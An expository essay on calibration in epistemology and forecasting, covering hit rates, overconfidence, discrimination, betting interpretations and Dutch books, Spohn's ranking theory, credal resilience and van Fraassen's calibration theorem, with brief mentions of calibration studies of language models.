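# Calibration and belief strength: when confidence can be read as a probability of being correct

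## Belief strength, correctness and calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how strongly an agent believes things and how often those things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days is calibrated at that number if it rains on about thirty of them. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces the practice of attaching numbers to predictions back to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, urged meteorologists to adopt it. Psychologists later gave quiz questions to ordinary people and compared their confidence with how often they were right, and researchers now do the same with AI systems, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Philosophers ask what a number such as 0.9 measures when someone attaches it to a belief, and what would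 make 0.9 a better number than 0.7.

### Strength and correctness

A person either has or lacks a full belief, whereas partial belief comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria and, less firmly, that it has more inhabitants than Budapest. Belief strength is the degree of partial belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. At 1 the person is certain that the proposition is true, at 0 she is certain that it is false, and at 0.5 she leans neither way.

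A strength above 0.5 need not amount to believing something outright. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, gives the case of his own trip to the office tomorrow. It is summer, he has no students to meet, and he may decide in the morning that the trip is not worth the effort. He is more confident that he will go than that he won't, yet he would not say that he believes he will go. (Whether outright belief is simply strength above some threshold is a separate dispute.)

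A number that measures belief strength need not be a probability, because probabilities must obey certain laws. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1. A juror can be 0.7 sure that the butler did it and 0.5 sure that the gardener did, while being certain that they didn't both do it. These belief strengths break the second law because they add up to 1.2. A set of belief strengths that obeys all the laws is called coherent. A credence is a belief strength understood as the agent's own probability for a proposition, and most philosophers who use the term hold that a rational agent's credences are coherent.

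Stated confidence is the number an agent reports, which can differ from how strongly the agent believes the claim. A surgeon who is 70% sure of a diagnosis may tell a nervous patient "90%". In most tests of calibration, only the reported number is available.

Many philosophers accept that a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* illustrates this by contrasting belief with imagination. Someone who believes that snow is black has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Correctness in this sense does not come in degrees. If Vienna does have more inhabitants than Budapest, Sophia's belief is just as true at strength 0.6 as it would be at 0.99.

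Belief strength is a fact about the agent, and holding a belief more firmly does not make it true, at least when it concerns something outside her, such as a city or tomorrow's weather. Coherence does not guarantee correctness either, since an agent can hold a thousand unrelated falsehoods at 0.95, and their negations at 0.05, without breaking any law of probability. Something further has to connect the 0.95 with a 95 percent chance of being right. For a single belief, it is not even obvious what that chance would be, because the belief is either true or false.

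### Why calibration belongs to sets of beliefs

The usual way out is to stop looking at one belief and count over many. An agent is calibrated over a set of beliefs if, for every strength p that occurs in the set,

P(true | strength = p) = p.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the equation means that a share p of the beliefs held at strength p are true. The hit rate of a set of beliefs is the share that are true, so calibration means that belief strength equals hit rate at every strength in use. The P on the left is the frequency of true beliefs in the set, not the agent's opinion, and the agent may not know its value.

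In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) write the same condition as E[y | p(x) = v] = v. Here x is a case, p(x) is the number the predictor gives it, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so the two formulas are equivalent.

A single belief held at 0.9 can therefore be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A set with one member has a hit rate of 1 or 0, so if the test applied to single beliefs, every belief short of certainty would fail it, whatever happened. In *Calibration*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) gives the example of a meteorologist who announces a 0.8 chance of rain. One day's weather does not make her forecast correct or incorrect, but a year of her forecasts can be tested for calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues similarly note that if a proposition someone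 held at 0.7 proves false, this does not discredit the 0.7. But if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 of them are true, something is badly wrong with the probabilities they assigned.

Because the condition applies to sets of cases, it also does not determine which number a particular case should get. Two forecasters might sort days differently, one by wind and the other by air pressure. If next Tuesday is a windy, high-pressure day, and 60 percent of windy days and 30 percent of high-pressure days are wet, the forecasters will announce 60 and 30 percent, and both may be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu note that these forecasts do not contradict each other, since each number is an average over a different group of days. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises the same problem for people who receive risk scores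 from an algorithm. Each person belongs to many groups, and the hit rate in one group does not determine that person's chance.

### An agent with 1,000 beliefs

Suppose an agent has 1,000 beliefs, and someone has checked whether each one is correct. The agent holds 400 at strength 0.6, 300 at 0.8 and 300 at 0.95.

| Belief strength | Beliefs | True | Hit rate | Strength minus hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
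| 0.60 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| All (mean 0.765) | 1,000 | 690 | 0.69 | 0.075 |

The first three rows give the points of the agent's calibration curve, which has belief strength on the horizontal axis and hit rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points all lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This agent's first point is on the diagonal, and the other two are below it, with the last one furthest away.

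Real people's numbers are seldom so tidy. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which experimenters collect many answers that they can check and sort them into bands of confidence, such as 0.60 to 0.69. They then plot the share of correct answers in each band against the band's average confidence.

An agent is overconfident at a given strength if that strength is higher than the hit rate of the beliefs held at it, and underconfident if it is lower. The agent in the table is calibrated at 0.6, overconfident at 0.8 and more overconfident at 0.95. If 285 of its 300 beliefs at 0.8 had been true, a hit rate of 95 percent, it would have been underconfident there. Even a timid person is overconfident in this sense if only 40 percent of the beliefs they hold at 0.6 are true.

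The same opinions can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how the propositions are worded. Suppose someone gives 0.2 to each of 100 propositions and 10 of them are true. This looks like overconfidence, because the strength is higher than the hit rate. But if the person is coherent, they also give 0.8 to each of the 100 negations, and 90 of those are true, which looks like underconfidence. Many experimenters avoid this ambiguity by having people first choose an answer (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?) and then say how likely it is to be right, on a scale that starts at 0.5. Likewise, each of the 1,000 beliefs in the table is the answer that the agent finds more likely.

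The bottom row, which compares the agent's mean strength of 76.5 percent with its overall hit rate of 69 percent, can mislead when errors run in opposite directions. Here none do, so the difference of 7.5 points is a fair summary. If 315 of the 400 weakest beliefs were true instead of 240, the overall hit rate would rise to 76.5 percent and match the mean strength exactly, but the agent would then be miscalibrated at all three strengths, too cautious at 0.6 and too sure at 0.8 and 0.95. The statistician A. P. Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), calls agreement between the two averages "overall calibration" and treats it as a minimal sanity check. The definition above is stricter because it requires agreement at each strength.

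Miscalibration of this size can cause large losses for anyone who takes the numbers at face value. Suppose that acting on a true belief gains 1 unit and acting on a false one loses 9, so that acting pays off only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent. An agent that reads strength 0.95 as a 95 percent chance will act on all 300 of its strongest beliefs, expecting to gain 285 and lose 135, for a net gain of 150. It actually gains 240 and loses 540, for a net loss of 300. Gopalan and Hu see the main practical value of calibration in decisions of this kind. Someone whose only information about rain is a calibrated forecast can decide whether to take an umbrella by treating the forecast as the true probability.

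### Discrimination

The table also shows that the agent's stronger beliefs are true more often than its weaker ones, with the hit rate rising from 60 to 70 to 80 percent. Discrimination is how well belief strength separates true beliefs from false ones, whatever numbers the agent uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that forecasters call this property "resolution" and psychologists call it "metacognitive sensitivity".

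*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains a common measure of how well belief strength separates true beliefs from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true belief is stronger than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. An agent whose belief strengths don't help separate them scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The measure is called the area under the curve, or AUC, though the curve is not the calibration curve. The agent with 1,000 beliefs has a modest score of about 0.61. GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, scored 0.778 on a set of multiple-choice questions, and it was overconfident on them too.

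An agent can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination, meaning that its belief strengths don't help tell true beliefs from false ones. This would happen if the agent knew only that 69 percent of its beliefs were true and held every one at 0.69. Dawid gives a weather example in *On Individual Risk*. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50 percent every evening is calibrated, and so is one who says 100 or 0 percent and is always right.

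An agent can also have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100 percent to every correct answer and 99 percent to every wrong one. Anyone who knows the pattern can pick out each error, even though all the answers given 99 percent are wrong. Discrimination depends only on the order of the strengths. If the agent in the table held the same three groups of beliefs at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its AUC would still be 0.61 and its calibration would be perfect.

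### What 0.95 might mean

The meaning of the agent's 0.95 is still open, even for one of the 300 strongest beliefs, such as that the Danube flows through Belgrade. The number has four main interpretations, which differ on what would make it a bad one.

A confidence of 95% that the Danube flows through Belgrade may be a betting rate, meaning that the agent would regard 95 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief this way, though Titelbaum reports that philosophers now tend to treat betting behaviour as one aspect of a degree of belief rather than its definition.

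The number may instead measure resistance to revision, or how much contrary evidence the agent would need before giving up the belief. Two people might pay the same 95 cents for the ticket, but one would drop the belief on seeing a map that contradicted it, while the other would conclude that the map was wrong. If the number measures this resistance, it is far from clear that a record of 240 true beliefs in 300 counts against it.

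On the hit-rate reading, 0.95 is the share of beliefs like this one that the agent expects to be true, so the same record counts directly against the agent's confidence. Van Fraassen defends a view of this kind, in which a forecaster in effect places the day in a class of days and estimates how often it rains in that class.

On the remaining view, 0.95 is an estimate of the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Williams and Pettigrew write in *Accuracy and Calibration* that a higher number is more accurate if the proposition is true, and a lower one if it is false. The best-known measure of this accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between belief strength and truth value. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, also prefers to see a forecast as an estimate of the event, because he then doesn't have to suppose that a "true"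 probability of rain exists for the forecaster to get right. Unlike the hit-rate reading, this view allows even a single belief at 0.95 to be scored.

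## Belief strength as betting odds or as resistance to revision

Two of the four readings of a belief strength of 0.95 define it by what the agent would do, either bet at that rate or resist revising the belief. An agent could do either while being right about very little, so any connection between belief strength and how often the agent is right must come from something other than these definitions.

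### Strength as a price

In *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) thought that talk of a belief "two-thirds of certainty" was empty unless someone could explain how to measure it. He rejected the idea that stronger beliefs come with a stronger feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He proposed instead that the strength of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. The person need never actually do so, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. Someone who seldom thinks about the shape of the earth still believes that it is round.

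Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the two roads is probably the right one. He sets off along it and sees a man across the fields who could tell him for certain. The surer the traveller is, the less far he will walk to ask. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 100 units to him and the wrong place 0, and that the longest walk he would make costs him 5. If he asks, he ends up with 95. If he doesn't, he can expect 100 × p, where p is the strength of his belief that he is on the right road. At the longest walk he would make, the two options are equally good to him, so p = 0.95. In general,

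p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w),

where d is the longest distance he would go, f(d) is what that walk costs him, and r and w are the values of arriving at the right place and the wrong one.

A bet is a simpler choice of the same kind. In de Finetti's version of the view, an agent believes a proposition to degree 0.9 if it would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true. The agent must be willing to take either side because, if it only had to buy, it could safely name a low price.

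Ramsey thought betting was a sound but inexact way to measure belief strength. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but people may not bother about them. He therefore replaced money with whatever the person wants for its own sake, and showed how to measure how much they want it from their choices too.

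Ramsey's procedure starts with a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she would rather have a holiday than a bicycle. If she doesn't mind whether the holiday goes with heads and the bicycle with tails or the other way round, she believes "heads" to degree 1/2. Ramsey then uses the coin to compare differences in value. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. With enough of these comparisons, he can put all her outcomes on a numerical scale. To measure her belief in any other proposition, he finds a sure outcome that she values exactly as much as a gamble on it. If the gamble gives her something worth 10 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and she is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 9, her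 degree of belief is 0.9.

The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If a person's preferences among actions obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities and were maximising the expected value of the result. One axiom is that her preference between two options should not change when the same extra prize is added to both.

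### A book against the incoherent agent

The betting view comes with an argument that belief strengths ought to be probabilities. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. The agent therefore regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, the agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, losing 20 cents either way.

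| Agent's gain or loss, in cents | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for 60 | +40 | −60 |
| No-rain ticket, bought for 60 | −60 | +40 |
| Total | −20 | −20 |

The agent has paid $1.20 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return one dollar, so the bookmaker makes 20 cents without knowing anything about the weather. If the agent's credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect a dollar. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit, by either selling or buying the tickets, unless the two credences add up to 1.

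A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. Anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability is open to one. The juror in the previous section, who was 0.7 sure of the butler and 0.5 sure of the gardener, would pay $1.20 for two $1 tickets, of which at most one can pay out. Conversely, if an agent's credences are coherent, no finite set of bets at its own prices can guarantee a loss.

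The agent's valuations are inconsistent even if he sees the loss coming and refuses the second ticket. The bookmaker mostly serves to dramatize that inconsistency. A rain ticket and a no-rain ticket together are worth exactly a dollar, but the agent values them at a total of $1.20 when they are offered separately. Ramsey objected that such a person's choice would depend on the form in which someone offered him the options, "which would be absurd".

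Coherence constrains how credences fit together. An agent that gives 0.6 to rain, and 0.5 to strong wind given rain, has to give 0.3 to rain with strong wind. It doesn't tell the agent where to start. Ramsey says of a man about to draw a ball from an urn that his original expectations "may within the limits of consistency be any he likes". Someone who gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain every day in the Atacama Desert is perfectly coherent. She will lose money almost daily to anyone who takes the other side, but this is no Dutch book, because she would win on a wet day. (Dawid proved that a coherent agent must expect to be well calibrated, but she can expect this and be wrong.)

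### What a price can fail to show

The objections to defining belief strength by bets are much stronger than the objections to using bets to measure it. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) collects objections of both kinds.

Some people won't bet at all. A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin will not pay one cent for the rain ticket, but that doesn't show she is certain of a dry day. Ramsey's fair answer is that we are betting all our lives. Even a puritan who goes to the station to catch a train is betting that it will run. This answer does not work for Eriksson and Hájek's other character, a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences about how it turns out. No choice can reveal his degrees of belief, because he doesn't care what he gets. A defender of the betting view could insist that such a monk is impossible, or that he has no degrees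 of belief. Neither reply seems very attractive, since he could presumably look at the sky and think rain more likely than snow.

A second difficulty is that offering a bet can change the belief. Ramsey saw this too, and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that this disturbance undermines the definition, because whether someone would accept a bet depends on the credence she would have if offered it, which may differ from her current credence. For example, if a stranger offers you excellent odds against a horse you think is the favourite, you may suspect he knows something you don't and become less confident that the horse will win.

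Placing a bet can also affect whether the proposition is true. Suppose I am 95 percent sure that I will buy no betting tickets today. I would still pay nothing for a ticket on that proposition, because buying it would make the proposition false. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* traces this mismatch to a gap between an agent's credence in a proposition and her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. A betting price can reflect only the second. Treating the bets as hypothetical doesn't help, because the gap arises within the hypothetical situation. The gap is negligible for most propositions, since betting on them doesn't affect their truth any more than buying a ticket on the Danube affects the river.

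Betting prices also depend on how much people value the money at stake. A homeowner might pay $1,500 a year for insurance that pays $300,000 if her house burns down. Read literally, that price implies a credence of 1 in 200 in a fire. She may well think the real risk is 1 in 1,000 and pay the extra because the money would matter far more to her after a fire. Ramsey and Savage deal with much of this by measuring gains in value rather than dollars, but they need some assumptions about value to do so. If a woman would pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if some proposition is true, she may have a credence of 1/2 in it and value money equally either way. But she would pay the same price if her credence were only 1/3 and she valued money twice as much if the proposition were true. She would then break even, with one chance in three of a gain that counts double and two chances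 in three of an equal loss that counts once.

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat credence as a primitive concept, which can explain things without being defined in terms of anything else. On this view, bets are symptoms of credence, as the height of a mercury column is a symptom of temperature. This fits the cases above well. We can say that the homeowner's price exceeds her credence, and explain why, only because we already think of the two as different things. Ramsey's own comparison with electric current, which physicists first knew only through its effect on a compass needle, also fits this view quite well.

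The Dutch book argument is weaker if a person's credence can differ from the price they would pay for a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain might not be willing to buy both a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so might never lose money. A defender can still claim that a credence of 0.6 makes 60 cents a fair price for each ticket when nothing else interferes, and that nobody should regard $1.20 as a fair price for a dollar. I think that is enough to show something wrong with the two credences, but it relies on a principle about which prices are fair, which a critic can reject.

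### Strength as resistance

Two people might both pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Danube flows through Belgrade, but only one of them would change her mind if a map showed otherwise. The best-known attempt to measure this kind of difference is ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn began to develop in 1983.

Ranking theory grew out of the problem of revising beliefs more than once. *Ranking Theory* compares it with the standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In their theory, an order of entrenchment determines which beliefs to give up when someone learns something unexpected. The theory doesn't specify how entrenched the remaining beliefs are afterwards, so it offers little guidance on the next revision.

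Spohn's ranks are whole numbers, or infinity, that grade disbelief. Rank 0 means the agent doesn't disbelieve a possibility at all, higher ranks mean more disbelief, and infinity means the agent rules it out. At least one possibility must have rank 0, since something has to be the case. A proposition that could come true in several ways has the rank of the least disbelieved of them. An agent believes a proposition if the agent disbelieves its negation, and the negation's rank measures how firm the belief is.

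Call the two people Ana and Boris, and suppose that each is about to open an atlas.

| Rank of disbelief | Atlas puts the Danube in Belgrade | Atlas puts it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It flows through Belgrade (both) | 0 | 2 |
| It doesn't (Ana) | 3 | 1 |
| It doesn't (Boris) | 7 | 5 |

Both believe that the river flows through Belgrade, Ana with firmness 1 and Boris with firmness 5. Each disbelieves to degree 2 that the atlas is mistaken. The atlas turns out to put the river elsewhere, which eliminates the first column. To update, each person subtracts the lower rank in the second column from both ranks there, so that one possibility again has rank 0. Ana's 2 and 1 become 1 and 0, and she now believes that the Danube doesn't flow through Belgrade. Boris's 2 and 5 become 0 and 3. He decides that the atlas is wrong, though his firmness has dropped from 5 to 3. A second atlas with the same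 mistake, from an unrelated publisher, would reduce his firmness to 1, and a third such atlas would change his mind.

Ranking theory has no fixed conversion between ranks and prices, so Ana and Boris can both pay 95 cents. Suppose instead that we describe them using only credences. If both start at 0.95, and both think that an atlas misplaces a river one time in 20 whether or not their own belief is true, the laws of probability take both of them to exactly 0.5 when an atlas contradicts them. We can then make Boris more stubborn than Ana only by giving him a different opinion of atlases.

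### Heads at 0.5, before and after 1,000 tosses

Equal credences can nevertheless differ in how easily new evidence changes them. In the usual example, an agent is about to see the first toss of an unfamiliar coin and regards every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any tosses, and it is also 1/2 (501/1,002) after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

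Four heads in a row raise the first credence from 0.5 to 5/6, or about 0.83, but raise the second, which also starts at 0.5, only to 505/1,006, or about 0.502. Effective Altruism Concepts' *credal resilience* uses a similar case and says that a credence backed by considerable evidence that the coin is fair would stay close to 0.5 after four heads.

The word "resilience" comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977) measures it as 1 minus the largest shift in credence that any evidence from a chosen set would produce. If the set consists of possible results of the next four tosses, the resilience of the 0.5 credence is about 0.67 before any tosses and 0.998 after a thousand. If the set also included the coin's exact speed and spin at launch, both credences might jump nearly to 0 or 1, and both would have a resilience of about 0.5. Resilience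 therefore depends on the kind of evidence, and there may be no such thing as a belief's resistance to evidence in general.

The agent would pay 50 cents for a ticket on heads in both states of mind, so the ticket price doesn't distinguish them. The states differ in how much the agent would pay to learn more. Suppose it can watch one more toss and then bet a dollar at even odds on either side of the coin. If it hasn't seen any tosses before, the result raises its credence in that side to 2/3, which makes the bet worth about 33 cents to it. If it has already seen 1,000 tosses, watching one more is worth about a tenth of a cent.

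The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), draws a general distinction between the balance and the weight of evidence. The balance is how far the evidence favours a proposition over its negation, and the credence itself reflects this. The weight is how much evidence there is, which tends to show in how stable the credence is. The balance is the same at 0 and 1,000 tosses, but the weight differs. The economist John Maynard Keynes had called weight in this sense the "weight of argument". Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's term because "weight of evidence" has other uses, including a legal one in which it means the balance of the evidence on guilt or innocence, which Joyce contrasts with weight.

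Peden examines a way of measuring weight using imprecise credences, where an agent has a range of probabilities instead of one. Before any tosses, the range for heads might run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while 500 heads in 1,000 tosses might narrow it to between 0.47 and 0.53. He applies the measure to a puzzle from Karl Popper, who asked how 1,000 tosses could be excellent evidence about a coin if they left the probability of heads unchanged. On this approach, the tosses change the agent's credence by narrowing its range.

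### Ranks tried on people

Philosophers devised these measures to describe how people should reason, and psychologists have seldom tested them. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) reports six experiments in which University of Waterloo students gave ranks of disbelief. Go and Anderson argue that ranks avoid some of the trouble people have with probabilities and may be closer to how people represent uncertainty.

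The students had little difficulty with the task. In the first experiment, 168 students imagined meeting a lifelong resident of Quebec who speaks only one language, and typed a number for how surprised they would be by each language. The median was 0 for French, 1 for English and 9 for Japanese. In later experiments they also mostly avoided disbelieving both a proposition and its negation, as ranking theory requires. The exception was a lottery in which they held 900 of 1,000 tickets. Many disbelieved to some degree both that they would win and that they would lose.

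Participants did not follow Spohn's rule for "or". Someone who gives Spanish a rank of 5 and Urdu a rank of 10 should give "Spanish or Urdu" a 5, since an "or" statement is only as hard to believe as the easier of its two parts. In the first experiment, 39 percent of the answers matched the lower rank and 35 percent matched the higher one. Go and Anderson conclude that people tend to average. This is a serious departure, because the rule is one of the main conditions that define a ranking function.

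In the fourth experiment, students played hide-and-seek against computer opponents, each of which favoured certain rooms with fixed probabilities. When the question was about hiding and the opponent used three rooms equally, 56 percent of students gave ranks that matched the true pattern, while 31 percent gave probabilities that did. Go and Anderson count this in favour of ranks, but it is easier to give three rooms the same rank than to give each a probability of one third. Across all the opponents, the stated probabilities tracked the true ones more closely (a correlation of 0.87) than the ranks did (0.77).

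The sixth experiment used a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No credences fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second, once yellow is removed from both sides, implies the reverse. Of the 290 students in the experiment, 49 percent made this pair of choices in their first bets, but only 8.6 percent gave ranks with the same pattern. The students' ranks and bets were practically uncorrelated.

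This is a problem for inferring belief strength from betting behaviour. It is weaker evidence for ranks, because a student could rank red and black equally but had to choose one in a single bet. When the students made each choice four times and could show indifference by splitting their bets, the combined share with the paradoxical pattern fell to 1.4 percent. Much of the advantage of ranks may come from allowing ties, which a question about probabilities also allows.

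Go and Anderson also argue that ranks represent ignorance better than probabilities do. A person with no opinion on whether a coin will land heads can give rank 0 to both heads and tails, whereas Go and Anderson describe a Bayesian's prior of 0.5 as generally "very strongly held". The untossed coin is a counterexample, since four tosses are enough to move the probability away from 0.5. Ranks for heads and tails don't distinguish an untossed coin from one tossed a thousand times either, because both ranks are 0 before the first toss and can still be 0 after the thousandth. The difference appears only in the ranks for claims about the coin's bias, just as it appears in a Bayesian's credences for those claims.

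The experiments did not test resistance to revision. Participants answered questions about surprise, but none of them stated a rank, received evidence against the belief and then stated a new rank. Go and Anderson name belief revision as one of the most interesting subjects for further work.

### What an observer can learn

An agent's betting prices alone don't show how often it is right, even if they are coherent. Suppose that the agent with 1,000 beliefs, which held 300 of them at 0.95, is perfectly coherent, so that no Dutch book can be made against it. Only 240 of those 300 beliefs were true. An observer who had seen the record could therefore sell the agent, for 95 cents each, a ticket on every one of the 300 that pays $1 if the belief is true. The observer would take in $285, pay out $240 and keep $45. If 297 had been true, the observer would have lost $12 on the same sales. The prices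 are the same in both cases, so the observer needs the record to know whether to buy or sell.

Ramsey noted that a belief of degree m/n leads to the action that would be best if the situation came up n times and the proposition were true in m of them. An observer who infers a degree of belief of 0.95 from an agent's betting prices can therefore conclude that the agent acts as if it would be right 95 times in 100. The betting view does not settle whether the agent would actually be right that often, because that depends on the world.

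An observer can learn even less about truth from firmness. If all the ranks in the Danube example are multiplied by 10, Ana still changes her mind after one atlas and Boris after three. Firmness 5 on one scale is firmness 50 on the other, so neither number can stand for a particular hit rate. Go and Anderson's students chose their own scales, some going up to 10 and others to 100. An observer could collect all of Boris's beliefs at firmness 5 and count how many are true. If 60 percent were true, Boris would have broken no rule of ranking theory, and his ranks would still correctly describe how much evidence it would take to change his mind.

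Whether firmness indicates being right depends on where the firmness came from. Boris's ranks could be the same whether he grew up beside the river or heard about it once from an uncle he never contradicts. Even firmness that comes entirely from good evidence need not mean a high chance of being right. The agent that has watched 1,000 tosses has an extremely resilient credence in heads, but heads will come up only about half the time.

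To get a hit rate from any of these dispositions, the observer has to group the belief with others and count how many are correct. Ramsey thought that no actual frequency belongs uniquely to a partial belief, because someone first has to decide what kind of case the belief is an instance of, and he called that choice "to some extent arbitrary".

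## Belief strength as the share of such beliefs that are true

A belief has a hit rate only once it is assigned to a kind of case, and Ramsey suggested classifying it by the habit that produced it. His example is a person who concludes, on seeing a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome. If she will always think the same way about yellow toadstools, Ramsey says, her confidence each time should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. If nine in ten are, the best strength for this habit to produce is 0.9.

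He thought this followed from what a degree of belief is. Suppose she gains 5 units from eating a wholesome toadstool and loses 1 from eating an unwholesome one, and 90 in every hundred yellow toadstools are unwholesome. If her habit leads her to believe only to degree 0.5 that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, she will eat every one she finds, and over a hundred of them she will gain 50 units and lose 90. At 0.9 she would leave them alone. Too high a degree of belief can also hurt her, by making her refuse meals that would be worth the risk.

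Ramsey would praise or blame an opinion according to the habit behind it, because a single opinion is only true or false, while a habit has a record of how often it is right. He applied this idea widely. How far to trust a faint feeling of remembering an event depends on how often the event really happened when people have that feeling. Inductive reasoning is reasonable, in his view, because the world is such that it mostly leads to true opinions. The main attraction of the hit-rate view is that, unlike coherence or firmness, it ties the number to the world, since a confidence of 0.9 fits when nine in ten such beliefs are true.

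### Reasonable and vindicated judgments

Van Fraassen turned this idea into a theory of what probability judgments are for. He first distinguishes whether a judgment is reasonable from whether it is vindicated, using the example of deciding to spend an evening at the theatre. The decision is reasonable or unreasonable depending on the reviews, the price and the alternatives, which the person can consider beforehand, while its vindication depends on how good the play turns out to be. A reasonable decision can lead to a dreadful evening, but van Fraassen holds that a decision is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it.

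The Dutch book argument has the same form. It treats a judgment as an offer to bet, which is vindicated by not losing money, and incoherent prices make a loss unavoidable. Van Fraassen instead treats a judgment as vindicated by calibration. Suppose a forecaster puts each day in exactly one class and announces how often she thinks it rains on days of that class. His calibration lemma shows that she will be perfectly calibrated if her estimates are correct for the days she faces.

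The proof is short. Take all the days on which she announced some number r. She gives every day in a class the same number, so these days make up one or more whole classes, containing n₁, n₂, …, nₖ days. It rained on a share r of the days in each class, so the number of rainy days is

r·n₁ + r·n₂ + … + r·nₖ = r·(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ),

which is a share r of all the days on which she announced r. The proof works for any way of dividing up the days, which is why one forecaster can sort them by wind and another by air pressure and both can be calibrated. It does assume that she isn't unlucky. She might know exactly how often it rains on windy days in general and still face a freakishly dry year.

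Van Fraassen then asks which sets of credences could be vindicated in this sense. His theorem is that an agent's credences can come as close as anyone likes to perfect calibration, in some possible record, if and only if they obey the laws of probability. (He asks for closeness because a hit rate in a finite set is always a fraction, and a credence such as 1/√2 is not.)

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.2 to rain all day, 0.3 to dry weather all day, and 0.6 to one or the other. In any collection of days on which she would give these numbers, the shares of days that are wet throughout and dry throughout must add up to the share that are one or the other. Her first two numbers add up to 0.5, not 0.6, so at least one of the three must differ from the actual share by more than three percentage points. If she had said 0.5 instead of 0.6, a hundred days with 20 wet throughout, 30 dry throughout and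 50 mixed would fit her numbers exactly. The general proof of this half builds such a collection for any coherent credences, using more days to get a closer fit.

The philosopher Abner Shimony had presented similar results in a public lecture in 1978, and published an argument from calibration to the laws of probability ten years later. Such arguments need the premise that it is irrational to give up all chance of the best result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) includes an objection to this premise. Someone who takes a guaranteed £99 over a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing gives up all chance of £100, and this seems sensible. The objection does not affect the theorem that incoherent credences cannot match any possible record, but it takes a further argument to show that an agent must keep a perfect match possible.

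### Blue jays and cardinals

Coherent credences could be calibrated in some possible world and still be badly calibrated in the actual one. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn asks what makes a process for forming credences reliable in the actual world. A process that forms full beliefs is usually considered reliable if most of those beliefs are true. This idea extends naturally to credences in two ways. A process might be reliable if its credences are close to the truth on average, or if each credence matches the share of propositions assigned that credence that turn out true.

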